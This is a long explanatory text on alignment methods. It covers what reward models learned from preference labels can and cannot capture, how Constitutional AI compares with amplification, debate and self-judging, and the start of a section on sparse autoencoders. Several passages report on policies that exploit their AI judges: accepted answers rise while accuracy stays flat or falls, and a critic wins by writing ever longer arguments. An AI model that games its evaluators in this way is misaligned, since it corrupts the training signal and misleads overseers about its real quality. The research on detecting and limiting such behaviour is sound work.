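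The choice contains much less information than the labeller's values. It doesn't record why the labeller chose A, how close the decision was, or that the labeller would have chosen B if the writer were ten years old. Perhaps the labeller wanted an answer that was honest and kind, but neither answer was both.

Written instructions also affect the choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's researchers prioritised helpfulness in InstructGPT's training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The same person could therefore choose different answers at the two stages without any change in values. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) asks whether professional labellers follow their instructions or their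 own values, a question the labels alone can't settle.

Developers then pool the labels from many people and fit a single score to them, usually without giving the reward model data on who made which choice. Some projects collect graded judgements. Labellers for early Claude models, for example, used an eight-point scale. But almost everyone reduces such judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, as Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

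### Whose preferences InstructGPT's developers used

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular set of labellers, who were paid and worked under specific instructions. These were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers had chosen them partly for how often their labels matched the researchers' own.

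Other people influenced the result too. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and many of those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. The labellers usually couldn't see why a customer wanted an answer.

The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons, so for most pairs we can't tell whether a second labeller would have disagreed. They concluded that their method could align a model to a specific group for a specific application, but did not claim to have found the right group.

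Lambert, Gilbert and Zick recommend the name "reward models of preference". They want the name to reflect that developers use these models as optimization targets, without implying that the models accurately represent human values. The word "value" makes the confusion worse because a value function in reinforcement learning predicts future reward, whereas a human value usually means a moral or ethical principle.

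They also list assumptions behind RLHF practice, including that pairwise preferences are a suitable basis for human values and that the collected training data is the only source of preferences in the model. Neither follows from the usual test of a reward model, which measures how often it agrees with labels kept out of training. In the studies that Lambert and colleagues cite, this agreement was roughly 60% to 75%. The test supports a claim about predicting choices, and "model of preference" means little more than that.

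### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons would leave part of the score undetermined. Adding 100 to both scores in the sky example changed nothing. More generally, if c(x) is any function of the prompt x, replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x) leaves every Bradley-Terry probability the same, because c(x) cancels in the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers about the blue sky at 2.0 and 0.5, and two drafts of an apology at 1.0 and −1.0. A second model gives the sky answers the same scores but scores the apologies at 11.0 and 9.0. The gap within each pair is the same, so both models predict the same choices between answers to the same prompt. Yet the first model scores the better sky answer above both apologies, and the second scores it below both. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't show which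 model is right.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave a constant undetermined in that prompt's scores. This rarely matters when a developer chooses among answers to one prompt, and it doesn't change the best RLHF policy, as the DPO derivation shows. It matters if a developer keeps every answer that scores above 1.0, whatever the prompt, because a score of 1.0 may not mean the same quality on different prompts. InstructGPT's developers shifted all the scores so that the labellers' example answers averaged zero, but that sets one overall constant, not a separate one for each prompt.

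Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 100 labellers compare answers A and B. Sixty always choose A and would gain 1 unit of welfare each from getting it instead of B. The other 40 always choose B and would lose 5 units each if they got A. The Bradley-Terry model fits the 60% share with a gap of

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405

in favour of A. But giving everyone A instead of B changes average welfare by (60 × 1 − 40 × 5)/100, which is −1.4.

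If the 60 gained 10 units each instead of 1, average welfare would rise by 4, but the labels and the fitted gap would be the same. They would also be the same if every labeller were undecided and chose A 60% of the time. Asking each labeller several times would show whether they were undecided, but not how much anyone stands to gain or lose.

Optimization can make the majority's advantage much larger. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the best RLHF policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, and so chooses A 98% of the time, although 40% of the labellers wanted B.

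The example assumes that units of welfare are comparable between people, which economists dispute. Someone who rejects this assumption can't say that B is better on average, but they can't use the fitted gap to determine which option is better either.

### When labels depend on missing information

Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. In the example above, it is the labeller's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduces the idea with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, while some low-income students miss information they need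 to afford college.

A Bradley-Terry reward model combines preference labels by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers. This has been proved for the case where data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any score.

Under this rule, adding a third answer can change the order of the first two. Suppose the 60 labellers rank A above B above C, and the other 40 rank B above C above A. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70%. The fitted score now puts B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

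Here the change happens to favour the answer with higher average welfare, but the rule has no information about welfare. If C is replaced with an answer D that the 60 rank between A and B and the 40 rank last, A's average becomes 80% and B's 40%.

If hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every answer's utility, then under mild conditions the fitted scores still rank answers by their average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. If people gave numerical utilities instead, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average. The labellers would have to use comparable scales, however, and giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous in some settings.

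Labelling criteria can be hidden context too. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, labellers made some comparisons based on helpfulness and others based on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of these prompts, the combined model for 25%, and the harmlessness model for 4%. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

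The proposed remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer and use the low end, which penalizes answers that satisfy one criterion and badly fail the other. This doesn't require information about which criterion each labeller used. With one version, the figure fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model.

### When a "reward" is an advantage

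The fitted score may not be a reward in the technical sense. A reward applies to a single step, and an agent tries to maximise the total over time. But people comparing two pieces of behaviour may also consider where each one leads, so a score fitted to their choices may reflect more than the rewards at each step.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point for every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a labeller who counted only the reward within the clips would have no preference. Most people would presumably prefer the first, which leaves the robot three steps from the goal instead of seven. If it then takes the shortest route, its total reward, including the clip, is −5 in the first case and −9 in the second.

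Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show what happens if people choose in this way. The fitted function then approximates the optimal advantage

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

where V\*(s) is the best total reward available from situation s, and Q\*(s, a) is the best total available after first taking action a. In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. The advantage already takes the future into account, so an agent can simply choose the action with the highest advantage at each step.

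Using an exact advantage function as a reward does little harm. Knox and colleagues prove that it leaves the best policies unchanged, and it sped up learning in their experiments. But adding a constant to every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so those comparisons can't rule one out. If the constant is 1.5, each step towards the goal earns 1.5 and each step away earns −0.5. The robot can then earn 1 point each time it steps away and back, so it has no reason to reach the goal. With a negative constant, an agent may end a task too early.

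Adding clips that run past the end of the task, where the reward is zero, helps determine the constant. In small grid worlds, this greatly improved results for agents that treated the advantage as a reward. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is "typically not ruinous", which may explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reading to chatbots. Developers usually train on one reply at a time, as though nothing later in the conversation matters. Suppose a labeller prefers a clarifying question to a hasty guess. The question has little value by itself, but it makes a good next answer more likely. If the score already includes the expected value of that answer, training on single replies makes sense. Summing scores over a whole conversation would be riskier, because an arbitrary constant in each score could encourage an assistant to prolong the conversation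 or cut it short. Knox and colleagues offer this as a better interpretation of existing methods, but their experiments didn't involve language models.

### What the scores respond to

The mathematics shows what labels can't determine, but not what a particular reward model has learned from them. One of Lambert's slides shows an annotator choosing "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower" over plain "Paris." The annotator may have preferred the extra facts or the longer answer. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to reward either facts or length and still fit the labels.

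Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured such influences in an open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each conversation for the two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 others, including eloquence and positive tone. They then estimated each feature's "feature imprint", which is how much it added to the score when the others stayed the same.

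Training on this dataset clearly shifted the reward model towards harmless text, as intended. Before it, an earlier version of the model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things equal. After it, the model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. Eloquence still raised the score, but by 0.81 points instead of 1.40.

The trained model still scored the answer labellers had rejected above the one they had chosen in 26% of pairs, a failure Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had matched the labellers' choice and the trained one did not. But some of these labels may have been doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo picked the labellers' choice only 34% of the time where neither version matched it, compared with 86% where both did. The trained model's 74% agreement with human labels also isn't obviously poor, since InstructGPT's labellers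 agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, though the datasets differ.

To test the effect of style more directly, the researchers rewrote a random 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made a preferred answer sound less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13%. Changes in eloquence had no statistically significant effect. The test therefore found small style effects, but it relied on another language model to judge which features a text has.

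Some influences come from outside the preference data, such as the language model that developers normally build a reward model from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

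The difference extended beyond those two words. Words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", ranked higher in Llama-based models, while words about relationships, such as "friends", ranked higher in Gemma-based ones. The original language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In other runs, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. A reward model built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000, so that number isn't a general threshold. A pair of Gemma and Llama reward models from outside the study still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though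 their training method may have preserved more of the original models.

These experiments mostly concern one-word answers, so they don't show how much the bias affects a long reply. But they refute the assumption that all the preferences in a reward model come from its preference data. Rewriting the labelling instructions would be a poor remedy for this kind of bias. Developers would do better to compare several base models or collect more data on the choices where those models differ.

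### Choices as evidence about values

People's choices are still useful. Someone who values honesty will usually choose honest answers more often than someone who doesn't, and people can often judge an answer they couldn't have written. Training on choices also works in practice. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time.

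Developers can also repair several of the losses described above. They can collect more than one label for each pair, keep the graded judgements, record who made each choice, or predict a range of scores. The InstructGPT paper suggests giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. On this view, a reward model is a rough measurement of values, and better elicitation makes it more accurate.

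*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) replies that preferences should not be treated as basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A preference only ranks one option above another, whereas "thick" concepts such as honesty and beauty also describe what they evaluate. To predict a person's choice in a new situation in a way the person would endorse, we need to know the reasons for their earlier choices. The labeller who chose the blunt review might have done so because it was honest or because its list of faults was useful. Those reasons would lead to different choices between a candid answer with no details and a flattering one full of practical advice.

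They also argue that some values have no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. A single score can't represent that, and more comparisons would only make the forced ranking more precise.

Choices alone also don't separate values from mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour can fit both a person who pursues certain preferences and one who systematically acts against them. Ruling out the second interpretation requires assumptions about how people think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention.

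The reply is a convincing objection to the claim that a reward model contains people's values, but not to using their choices as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values on a single scale. For general assistants, they would replace preferences with standards that suit the assistant's role and are agreed by the people it affects. Those people would still disagree, so someone would have to collect and reconcile their judgements. Better elicitation can address the loss of information about disagreement and strength of preference. But developers have to ask people for their reasons to recover them, and the data then includes more than bare comparisons.

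The claim that reward models learn human values describes what their developers intend. An instructor could write: "This reward model predicts which of two answers to the same prompt these labellers would choose under these instructions. Its developers hope these predictions track human values. The score doesn't show why the labellers preferred an answer or how much the choice mattered to anyone."

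### Reward models alongside tests, rubrics and constitutions

By 2026, a smaller share of reinforcement learning on language models uses reward models fitted to human choices. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a correct answer or a passed test directly. A passed test is evidence that the answer meets the conditions somebody wrote into the test, not that anyone prefers it. Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, for example when they want a better poem or a kinder tone. A teacher who describes all reinforcement learning on language models as learning from human preferences is therefore out of date.

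Preference data may contain no human choices. Lambert describes a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters. Developers generate one answer with the lowercase instruction and one without it, then automatically mark the lowercase answer as preferred. A reward model trained on such pairs learns something useful about following instructions, but not what a group of labellers values. Smart and colleagues saw a trend in pre-2025 research papers towards model judges and simulated people, which they call "alignment without humans".

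Rubrics and written constitutions restore some of the missing reasons. A rubric for the short-story example might give three points for identifying the main faults and two for tactful wording. A critic can then object to the criteria or the weights, which is much harder with a single fitted score. But a judge, usually another language model, still has to decide what counts as tactful. Base models can pass their biases on to reward models, so it makes sense to check whether judges from different model families apply the same rubric differently. A policy can also learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers, as the medical example in the section on Goodhart's law showed.

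A constitution can name honesty and kindness and explain why they matter. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) treats such written values as an alternative to preferences, but criticizes plain text for not committing to any account of what values are or how they are structured. A constitution that includes both honesty and kindness, for instance, may not settle what to do when they conflict. Whoever applies it has to decide, and in Constitutional AI this is usually a model.

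Publishing a document doesn't show that training followed it. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but Lambert points out that the steps from specification to data to model behaviour remain largely unaudited. Outsiders can't inspect most companies' labels or reward models. They can test whether the finished model behaves as the document describes, but if it doesn't, they usually can't tell whether the cause was the instructions, the labels, the reward model or later training.

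## How AI feedback differs from amplification

Amplification is designed to make the overseer more capable than the model it trains, while AI feedback is not. In AI feedback, a model applies a constitution, so supervision no longer depends on how many answers people have time to read. A course can easily group the two methods together because both use models to supervise models.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

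Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification for tasks that no person can do or judge alone, such as designing a city's transit system. A person, H, works with several copies of the current model, X. The team is written Amplify^H(X). To compare two transit designs, H might ask one copy about costs, another about usefulness and another about risks, then weigh up their answers. Training repeats this cycle:

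1. H splits a question into subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate H's part, so that the team can answer many more questions without taking up H's time.
3. X learns to give the team's final answer directly, without the subquestions. This step is the distillation.
4. The improved X replaces the old copies, and the team moves on to harder questions.

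At first X answers at random, so it can learn only from the simple questions that H answers alone. Once it has learned those, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by searching through possible moves and then training its network to choose good moves without the search. But amplification has no outside score like the result of a board game, which the rules determine, and its goal is implicit in how H splits questions and combines answers.

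Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of H. One problem was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. The program splits 20 shuffles, for example, into ten and then ten more. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed about 7,000 decompositions for this problem, whereas ordinary training on these problems took tens of millions of correct examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

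The method depends on three conditions:

- Decomposition must work. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person can identify smaller parts of a task and do the smallest ones unaided. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course session, gives a reason for doubt. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an online chess game against a large group of amateurs, even though strong players coordinated them.
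- The team must do better than a single copy of X. A small advantage is enough, because X can learn from any improvement.
- Errors must not accumulate. Suppose X is right 99% of the time about some number of shuffles. The team needs two correct answers to double that number, so it is right about 98% of the time. If X copied every error, six doublings would reduce this to 53%. In the experiments the loss at each level was small, perhaps because a model can learn the rule behind answers that are mostly right.

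### The two phases of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless.

In the supervised phase, this model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to harmful prompts, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers wrote 16 principles with instructions for criticizing and rewriting, and drew one at random for each of four rounds. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.

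In the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, receives the conversation, one principle and both answers, and assigns each answer a probability of being the better one. Those probabilities, such as 0.7 and 0.3, become the label. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the process is the same as in RLHF. Training on labels like these is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

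Only the harm labels came entirely from a model, so people still contributed a great deal. Researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the models what to do. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, supplied all the helpfulness labels and compared the finished models.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as more harmless than models trained on human labels about harm. That comparison isn't entirely fair to the human labels, because the researchers had changed the instructions. Crowdworkers comparing the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older labels had probably rewarded evasion.

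### Comparing the conditions

| Condition | Amplification | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | H splits the question and copies of X answer the parts | Not met: the judge compares two whole answers |
| Overseer exceeds the model | Intended: H and several copies should beat one copy | Not required: the judge has a principle but normally no assistants |
| Errors don't accumulate | Each cycle can pass errors to the next | Only one cycle, but the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors |

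Each comparison applies one of the 16 principles to the whole of both answers, so having 16 of them isn't decomposition. The critiques go to the model that rewrites its answer. The feedback model never sees them, so they don't help it judge. With large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made little difference.

Bai and colleagues tested a technique that resembles amplification. Larger models judged a set of 438 test comparisons more accurately when they wrote a chain of thought before choosing, and averaging over five chains of thought helped a little more. *AGISF Week 4* counts chain-of-thought prompting as a form of amplification. On that loose reading, a judge that reasons first is slightly amplified, but it still has to outperform a policy that may be able to reason just as long.

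Constitutional AI could succeed without a more capable judge because the helpful model's main problem was probably its learned habit of complying with requests, including harmful ones, rather than ignorance. A similar model could often tell whether an answer was harmful when asked. The principles drew on this existing ability, which is useful but doesn't help with a question that neither model can answer.

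### When a model judges itself

If the judge and the policy are the same model, the judge needs some other advantage. Recognizing a good answer may be easier than writing one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive generation-verification gap as

Acc_ver(n) > Acc_gen

where Acc_gen is the chance that a single answer is correct, and Acc_ver(n) is the chance that the answer a verifier selects from n attempts is correct. The verifier can be as simple as a majority vote. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time. But if it gets the question right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time. Training on the majority answer would then teach the model its own most common mistake.

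*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that performance rose with repeated self-improvement and then plateaued. It links the plateau to less varied answers, since a vote adds nothing if all five attempts are the same. *Mind the Gap* (2024) varied the sizes of the writer and the verifier separately. Larger verifiers brought larger gains, but larger writers' mistakes were harder to detect, and using a small model to check a large one did not always help.

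A model's weaknesses in writing answers can also affect how well it judges them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model compared answers that a smaller model had written with and without user feedback. It correctly preferred the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where it could repair a flawed response by itself, but only 72.2% on queries where it needed the feedback to do so.

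Self-judging can also fail completely. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, reinforcing the answers the model itself accepted. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, this inflation disappeared. A panel of judges from three model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though every judge had to accept an answer for it to pass.

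The damage depends on how often the policy is wrong, because a judge can overrate only wrong answers. If accuracy is 20%, the acceptance rate can exceed it by at most 80 percentage points. When the policy could reason before answering and started at 84% accuracy, the acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by less than 9 points after training.

When the judge was told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer before using the policy's reduced this to 1.2%. Working independently, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the policy had got wrong. It was therefore much better at the task than the policy, as amplification requires, though it didn't split the problem into parts. Committing first offers much less protection on problems that the judge can't solve either.

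### Checking a book 1,000 words at a time

Suppose a checker can read only 1,000 words of source text per check and has to supervise a summary of a 100,000-word book. If every summary is a tenth as long as its source, the work divides like this:

| Level | Source text for one check | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 1,000 words of the book | 100 |
| Groups | Ten chunk summaries of 100 words each | 10 |
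| Whole book | Ten group summaries of 100 words each | 1 |

The 111 checks involve 111,000 words of source text, which is more than the book. But no single check exceeds the limit, so many people can share the work. Once the lower summaries are reliable, checking another version of the final summary requires reading 1,000 words instead of 100,000.

In Constitutional AI, the judge would receive two complete summaries and a principle such as "choose the more accurate summary". A judge with the same reading limit could read both, but if one names the gardener as the murderer and the other names the nephew, it couldn't tell which is right without the book. A model with a large enough context window could read the whole book, but it might misunderstand the plot in the same way as the model that wrote the summary.

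OpenAI tried the decomposed approach in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), training GPT-3 to summarize passages and then summarize those summaries. GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens at a time. Each step made the text five to ten times shorter. Human labellers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

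Just over 5% of the best model's whole-book summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. The model's whole-book summaries also scored lower than its summaries at any single step, because errors from every step ended up in the final text. If each of three steps keeps 90% of the important events, only 73% remain at the end.

The labellers judged each summary only against the text immediately below it, so they could miss errors from further down. The model was given only part of a chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* and summarized a request for a character's hand in a dance as a proposal of marriage. A labeller who read only the same part might well have agreed. Mystery novels are difficult for a similar reason, since a small detail may matter 50,000 words later.

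Wu and colleagues call their method a specific instantiation of iterated amplification, with some differences. A fixed program divided the books, training started with the smallest pieces, and they didn't distil the process into one model that goes straight from a book to its summary. The experiment is a good example of amplification when people can judge each part from its immediate source and the lower summaries keep what matters.

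### Helping the judge

An overseer can also become more capable without splitting a task into a tree of subtasks. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to critique summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. This supports amplification's central condition, because the assisted person notices more than the same person alone. But Saunders and colleagues found signs that models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques.

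The book experiment is also a form of recursive reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed, if the lower summaries are meant to help labellers judge the higher ones. In debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge. The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), tested debate only on images of handwritten digits. Like amplification, debate can break a question into smaller ones, but the models that answer them are defending a side instead of working as independent copies.

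AI assistance can also help people outside AI training. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court cases with an AI tool were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that human raters were better than a model at checking facts where the model's confidence was low, but not where it was high. This suggests that people's time is best spent on the cases the model is unsure about.

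Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared an assisted judge with ordinary AI feedback. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, receiving more reward when the judge rejected an answer. Accuracy with debate peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the unaided judge and 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

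The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters because developers who have no correct answers can't tell when to stop training. However, the critic needed limits, because a model that is supposed to help the judge can learn to exploit it instead. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments.

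A critic also has to offer something the judge lacks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on code and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it is sensible to measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, and whether the judge checks its claims, before relying on a critic.

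Human judges may gain more from debate than weak AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. People did not improve after hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

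Cooperation between models may suit the weakest judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. For one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with two stronger judges.

### AI feedback as early scalable oversight

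Constitutional AI can reasonably be called an early form of scalable oversight. Bai and colleagues use the term "scaling supervision" for techniques in which AI helps people supervise AI more efficiently, with less but higher-quality human input. Their method clearly fits this definition, because a short list of principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels about harm. They point out that RLHF was already a step in this direction, because a reward model rather than a person scores each answer during training.

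The original experiments support the claim that AI feedback can extend people's standards to more answers than people have time to label. They don't show that supervision stays reliable on tasks people can't judge, because crowdworkers could assess the answers, which is how the researchers knew the method had worked. Bai and colleagues say their hope for more powerful systems depends on the supervisor keeping up with the model's abilities and remaining aligned.

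The second of these conditions is also a problem for amplification. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that arguments for assisted oversight can be circular, because they rely on the assistant's safety to show that the system is safe. Christiano's original loop starts with a person working alone, who gives the first useful answers. In practice, though, the assistants are already capable pretrained models, so developers need separate evidence that these models are trustworthy.

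The two methods also call for different repairs. After too much training, Bai and colleagues' models told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Someone who thought of Constitutional AI as amplification might instead give the judge more assistants or split its task, although the judge could presumably already read these short answers well.

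By the tests used here, Constitutional AI is analogous to amplification and is intended as an instance of scalable oversight. A short note on the lecture slide could read, "The AI judge applies our principles to more answers than we could label. Nothing in the method makes the AI a better judge than we are, or more capable than the model it trains."

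## Whether sparse-autoencoder latents are a network's features

An overseer who can't judge a model's answers could try looking inside the model instead. Sparse autoencoders became a popular tool for this because they turn a network's activations into a list of items that people can often name, such as "legal citations" or "words starting with S". But even if people can name an item, it may not be a feature the network uses.

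### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so we can't assume that each number stands for just one.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a feature as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many of its activation values. Under the superposition hypothesis, it can represent more features than it has activation values because the directions can overlap.

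Suppose a network represents three features with two numbers. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart on a plane. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction then estimates how strongly that feature is present. If one feature is active at strength 1, the dot product is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once.

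Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the claim that networks store features as directions from the stronger claim that a linear calculation, such as this dot product, can read them back. They prove that even when features must be readable this way, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. Superposition is therefore mathematically possible on a large scale, though the proof doesn't show which features a particular model stores.

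### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate the overlapping directions again. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of latent strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) contains one strength for each latent, and σ is a function that sets most of them to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. W_enc holds the encoder's weights, and b_enc and b_dec are constants that the SAE also learns. In a common version, training minimizes

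‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths (never negative) multiplied by a number λ that sets the weight given to sparsity. Developers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each token.

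This loss doesn't depend on what the network does with the activation afterwards, so a latent that helps rebuild x lowers it whether or not the network uses that direction. The loss doesn't reward latents for being understandable either, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A person or a language model names each latent later by looking at the texts that activate it most. A name can predict when the latent fires and still describe something that only correlates with the latent's real role.

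This is why some researchers say "latent" instead of "feature". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses "latent" for a unit of the SAE, with its encoder and decoder weights, and "feature" for the concept that unit may represent. Many papers and websites still call the units features, so students have to work out which meaning an author intends.

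### Feature absorption

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular vectors of length 1. When it processes the word "short", both features are active at strength 1, so the activation is the sum of the two vectors.

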